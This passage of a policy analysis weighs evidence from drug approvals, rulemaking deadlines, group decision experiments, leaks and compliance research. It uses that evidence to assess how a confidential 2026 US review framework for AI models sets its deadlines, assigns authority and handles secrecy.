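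Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for signs that drug approvals were rushed even when no formal deadline required it. They collected 3,312 US drug approvals and 4,871 from Europe and Asia, going back to 1980. An even spread would put about 8% of approvals in each month, but December had 15% of the US approvals and 21% of the European and Asian ones. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and just before national holidays. For example, they rose before Lunar New Year in Asia, but not in the United States or the EU.

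Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, than drugs for the same type of disease approved at other times in the same year. The difference was larger for drugs approved in the busiest Decembers. Side-effect reports are an imperfect measure because popular drugs attract more of them, and Cohen and colleagues could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Their result is still the better evidence that regulators get careless when they hurry, because it doesn't depend on the disputed list of FDA deadlines.

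AI examiners also seem likely to rush at the end of a review period, but the effect might be harder to see. An FDA reviewer can refuse a drug, so a hasty approval is a visible, dated decision. Examiners under the 2026 order don't approve or refuse anything, so if they rushed, the result would be tests left undone. Outsiders also couldn't repeat Carpenter's comparison. They would need 1,400 cases to detect a difference as large as the one in the FDA's withdrawal figures, and at a dozen reviews a year, collecting them would take more than a century.

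The outcome when a deadline passes without a decision matters as much as the deadline's length. A drug stays off the market until the FDA decides, which gives the company a reason to answer the agency's questions quickly. Under the American AI Security Act, a model could go on sale if the deadline passed without a decision, so a developer might gain by answering slowly. The NSA would need the power to pause the deadline while it waits for the developer's answers.

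Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators re-examine some drugs approved in busy periods before the approval becomes final. Officials could apply this to AI by continuing to test a model while trusted partners use it. This would ease some of the pressure of the 30-day deadline without delaying the partners.

### Deadlines for writing a rule

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, studied what US agencies do when Congress or a court tells them to act by a certain date. Deadlines made agencies only modestly faster. Agencies under a deadline were also more likely to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Many courts excuse an agency that skips a required procedure for lack of time. Gersen and O'Connell point out that an agency may therefore welcome a deadline as a way to avoid consulting anyone.

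Sylvester (2024) found that US agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total. But they met nearly 80% of deadlines set by courts, according to the R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank. Enforcement probably explains part of the difference, since an agency that ignores a judge risks contempt of court. Judges also tend to set their deadlines later, after hearing how much time the agency needs, which makes them easier to meet.

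The R Street Institute also cites an argument by Stéphane Lavertu and Susan Webb Yackee that deadlines can increase delay. Gersen and O'Connell describe one way this could happen: an agency moves staff to work that has a deadline, which delays its other work.

Officials seem to have finished the framework on the last working day before the 2026 order's 60-day deadline, even though no court could have enforced that deadline. They could hardly have held a public consultation in that time, given that the Federal Reserve allowed about three months for comments on its stress-test models. Haste might also explain why the version that Axios' sources described did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", but officials may simply have wanted the discretion.

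Officials could have published the framework in August and taken comments afterwards, as agencies do with interim final rules, so haste does not explain the secrecy that followed.

There is some evidence that rules written quickly are weaker. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* compared agencies that put people from every relevant office on one team from the start with agencies that had one office write the draft and the rest approve it later. Teams usually finished sooner, but rules finished sooner also seemed more likely to lose in court, possibly because nobody on a team reads the finished draft with fresh eyes. A court can catch mistakes that a rushed agency missed in an ordinary regulation, but it can't do this for the AI framework unless somebody finds a way to challenge the framework's content.

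### One official or a group

Speed is the usual argument for giving a decision to one person. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, and the economist John Morgan tested this argument in two laboratory experiments. For *Are Two Heads Better Than One* (2000), they had Princeton students make the same kind of decision alone and in groups of five.

In one experiment, a computer drew red and blue balls from an electronic urn that began with equal numbers of each. At a random moment the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the players had to say which colour it was. Players who waited saw more evidence but lost points.

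In the other experiment, the players set interest rates for a simulated economy. At some point government spending rose or fell for good, without any announcement, and they had to work out what had happened and respond. Their score for each quarter was:

score = 100 − 10 × |unemployment − 5| − 10 × |inflation − 2|

With unemployment at 6% and inflation at 3%, for example, they scored 80. They lost another 10 points each time they changed the interest rate, so they had reason to be fairly sure before acting.

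Groups were no slower than individuals in either experiment, and groups that needed unanimity were no slower than those that decided by majority. Groups also scored roughly 3 to 4% better on average. The members of a group all saw the same data, so the improvement did not come from pooling different information. The published version, *Are two heads better than one* (2005), also rules out the explanations that a group just follows its average, median or best player, so something about the discussion itself seems to have helped.

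Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much evidence the players waited for, not by how many minutes they took. Five senior officials might need no more test results than one official would, but still take three weeks to find a time to meet.

The NSA Director has to consult other officials before deciding, so the US arrangement looks more like a group with a leader than a single person. In a later experiment at Berkeley, Blinder and Morgan expected groups with a designated leader to do better than groups without one, but found no evidence that they did. Larger groups did better than smaller ones, but the margin was small and often not statistically significant.

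These results give mild support to letting the consulted officials vote, as the five nuclear commissioners do, but they do not show that a committee would choose a better AI threshold. The students shared a single score, whereas the officials lead agencies with different aims. The head of CISA wants to protect networks, while the NSA also breaks into foreign ones and may see a model that finds exploitable flaws as an asset. The students also saw new inflation and unemployment figures every quarter, but a Director who sets the threshold too high may not find out until someone uses an uncovered model in an attack.

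### Holding one named official to account

Alexander Hamilton gave the classic argument for a single decision-maker in *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788). When several people share a decision, each can blame the others, and the public cannot tell which of them to punish. By this reasoning, naming the NSA Director was a point in the order's favour.

But Hamilton's argument assumes that the public can see what the official did. Americans know who is responsible for a confidential threshold, but they cannot judge whether it is a bad one. Only insiders can hold the Director accountable. The president can dismiss the Director, and the congressional intelligence committees can ask questions in closed session. These checks have some value, although both depend on people with many other things to oversee.

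Expecting to explain a decision can also improve it. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of the experiments, found that people thought more carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. When they knew the audience's views, they tended to shift towards them. A Director who answers mainly to the White House can probably guess what it wants to hear. Developers, critics and foreign governments would be a less predictable audience, but they never read the explanation.

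Secrecy also affects which mistakes come to light. If a model that the NSA left uncovered helps someone attack a power grid, investigators will soon ask who set the threshold. But if the NSA covers ten harmless models, the only outsiders likely to know are their developers, who have reasons to keep quiet. A Director worried about blame would therefore set the threshold too low. This is a prediction from incentives, not a finding. Pressure from industry works in the other direction, and apparently led officials to shorten the review period.

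De Mooy's proposal for yearly unclassified figures would make part of Hamilton's argument apply again. If the number of covered models tripled in a year, a journalist or senator who had not seen any of the tests could still ask the Director why.

### A leaked rulebook

In July 2014 *The Intercept* published the US government's rules for putting people on its terrorist watchlists. The National Counterterrorism Center's 166-page *Watchlisting Guidance* (2013) was unclassified, but the government had not released it. Papers, Please!, a civil liberties campaign, wrote in *US government's witchhunting manual made public* (2014) that officials withheld the guidance as "Sensitive Security Information" and that it did not legally bind the agencies that used it. The AI framework, as the White House official described it in August, was also unclassified, unpublished and not formally binding.

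Scahill and Devereaux (2014), in *The Secret Government Rulebook For Labeling You a Terrorist*, reported that government guidance let officials list a person on reasonable suspicion, without "concrete facts" or "irrefutable evidence". It also let a single White House official put whole categories of people on the no-fly list or the list for extra screening. Very few people outside the government could have known that one person held that power.

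The leak most helped travellers who thought they were on a list and their lawyers, who could now argue about the actual standard. Would-be attackers could read the document too. Attorney General Eric Holder had told a federal court earlier that year that disclosure would cause significant harm to national security. No public evidence shows that the leak caused such harm, although the government would have little reason to publish any.

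Officials kept the rule, and the government's 2018 overview of the watchlist still used reasonable suspicion as the standard. A federal appeals court upheld the system in 2021. Travellers on the no-fly list got a better way to challenge their listing, but the judge in *Latif* had ordered that change a month before the leak.

The "reasonable suspicion" standard probably survived because knowing it doesn't make it much easier to evade. People can't easily adjust their behavior to fall just short of it. A leaked compute cut-off for AI would be much easier to exploit, because a developer could train a model with slightly less compute.

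### A leak to paying clients

The Federal Reserve's leak went to a much smaller audience. In October 2012 Medley Global Advisors, which sells policy analysis to investors, sent its clients details of the Fed's closed September meeting a day before the Fed published its own record. Fortune (2017) notes that officials were then preparing a huge programme of bond purchases, and investors who knew what officials had discussed could trade before everyone else.

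The Fed's internal investigation did not fully explain the 2012 leak. Jeffrey Lacker, the president of the Richmond Fed, had spoken to a Medley analyst before Medley published its report. By Lacker's account, the analyst raised confidential details and he did not decline to comment, which suggests that the information first came from someone else (South China Morning Post's *Fed official quits early after taking blame for leak in 2012*). He did not fully disclose the conversation to investigators until 2015, according to Virginia Business' *Followup* (2017), and resigned in April 2017.

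By 2015 federal prosecutors and the futures market regulator were also looking into possible insider trading. Fortune (2015) reported that Medley argued it was a media organisation with press protections. Prosecutors did not charge Lacker, and nobody has publicly identified the original source.

The Fed announced the bond purchases in December 2012 as planned, but the leak damaged its reputation. Business Insider's *The Fed's leak is giving ammunition to its harshest critics* argued that critics on the left and right now had proof of a cover-up. "Proof" is too strong, but the Fed took more than four years to explain the leak, which made a cover-up easy to suspect.

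### Why the audience for a leak matters

When information leaks to the public, the government loses its secret, but all developers get the same information. The May 2026 draft and the August descriptions of the AI framework were public leaks, as was the 2011 memo on chemical security. A leak to one developer is worse in most respects. In the earlier worked example, a company that privately learned the cut-off gained an advantage worth up to a fifth of its model's value over a competitor that did not.

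Private leaks are also harder to discover. The Fed found out about its leak because Medley sent clients a written report. A developer that learned the AI cut-off privately would have no reason to write anything down, and would simply stop training its model just below the cut-off. The absence of any reports of such leaks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

Once officials discover a private leak, they can usually repair the unfairness only by telling everyone else. Regulation FD, which US securities regulators adopted in 2000, requires a company that accidentally gives one investor important information to publish it promptly. The government could adopt a similar rule for the AI framework, so that anything one developer learns about the criteria goes to every developer that might be covered. The information would not have to be made public, but companies that missed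 the August briefing would learn what the attendees were told.

### When openness makes a decision more acceptable

The groups that wrote to the White House in September predicted that secret governance of AI would reduce public confidence. Experiments partly support this prediction. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) had people read short accounts of how representatives made a decision about a school. Some accounts showed the decision-making, some gave only reasons afterwards, and some gave neither. The participants then said how acceptable they found the procedure.

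Officials who met behind closed doors could make people considerably more willing to accept a decision by carefully explaining their reasoning afterwards. Letting people watch the discussion worked better than this only if the discussion was respectful and rational.

The published version, *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, calls it naive to assume a straightforward link between transparency and legitimacy. Other studies support this view. In a 2013 experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found that transparency had little effect on trust in government and sometimes reduced it. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016), in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, describe the evidence as mixed and suggest that averages hide differences between people. For example, a document may reassure a reader who knows little about an agency but not one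 who already distrusts it.

In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, De Fine Licht (2014) argues that transparency does less good when officials must make trade-offs involving life, death or well-being. Many people object to seeing anyone weigh lives against money, so an honest explanation of such a choice may put them off even if they would have made the same one.

These results suggest that the US government could win some acceptance without revealing any test items, if it explained in general terms why it set the threshold where it did and what it weighed. The gain might be modest, because an AI threshold involves this uncomfortable kind of trade-off, between delaying useful products and risking attacks on hospitals or power stations. Both points are inferences from experiments about schools and local services. The participants were members of the public with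 little to lose, so the experiments don't show how a developer with a launch date would react.

### Perceived fairness and firms' compliance

Researchers can study how regulated firms behave as well as what they think. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite interviewed managers of Australian nursing homes after government inspections, then checked how well the homes met the standards at the next inspection. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), they found that compliance improved more where managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

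Their *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996) was less encouraging. It divided fairness into several elements, such as consistency, lack of bias and the chance to correct mistakes. Only one element, whether managers felt they had been able to put their side, predicted later compliance. Cause and effect are hard to separate in studies like these, since inspectors may be friendlier to managers who already intend to comply. Still, the result supports De Mooy's call for written reasons and a right of appeal.

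Firms also care whether their competitors obey. Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 US firms for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005). Only 42% could identify a particular case in which a court had severely punished another company in their industry, but 89% could recall some penalty against another company, and 63% had taken some action after hearing of one. Most of these firms were already complying. News of penalties mainly reassured them that spending money on compliance was not foolish, and reminded them to check their own procedures.

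Confidential AI reviews can't provide this reassurance. A developer that delays a launch for 30 days doesn't know whether its competitors are doing the same, because participants don't have to disclose that they took part. If developers react like the American firms in the survey, some will suspect that they alone are delaying. The government could reduce this suspicion by publishing participants' names without their results. No developer has said publicly that such doubts made it stay away, so this too is an inference.

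Søren Winter and Peter May surveyed about 1,500 Danish farmers for *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2001). Farmers complied partly from fear of detection and partly from a sense of duty, but awareness of the rules was also important, because people who don't know a rule can break it without meaning to. Similarly, a developer that never attended a briefing may want to cooperate and still store a model in the wrong way or come forward too late.

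Drug companies are the clearest example of firms supporting a demanding review whose terms they know. They pay more than $4 million for a full application, and their trade groups have backed renewing the FDA's fees and time goals every five years since 1992. But no company can sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval, so this support shows that they prefer a predictable review to a slow one, but not that they would volunteer for one.
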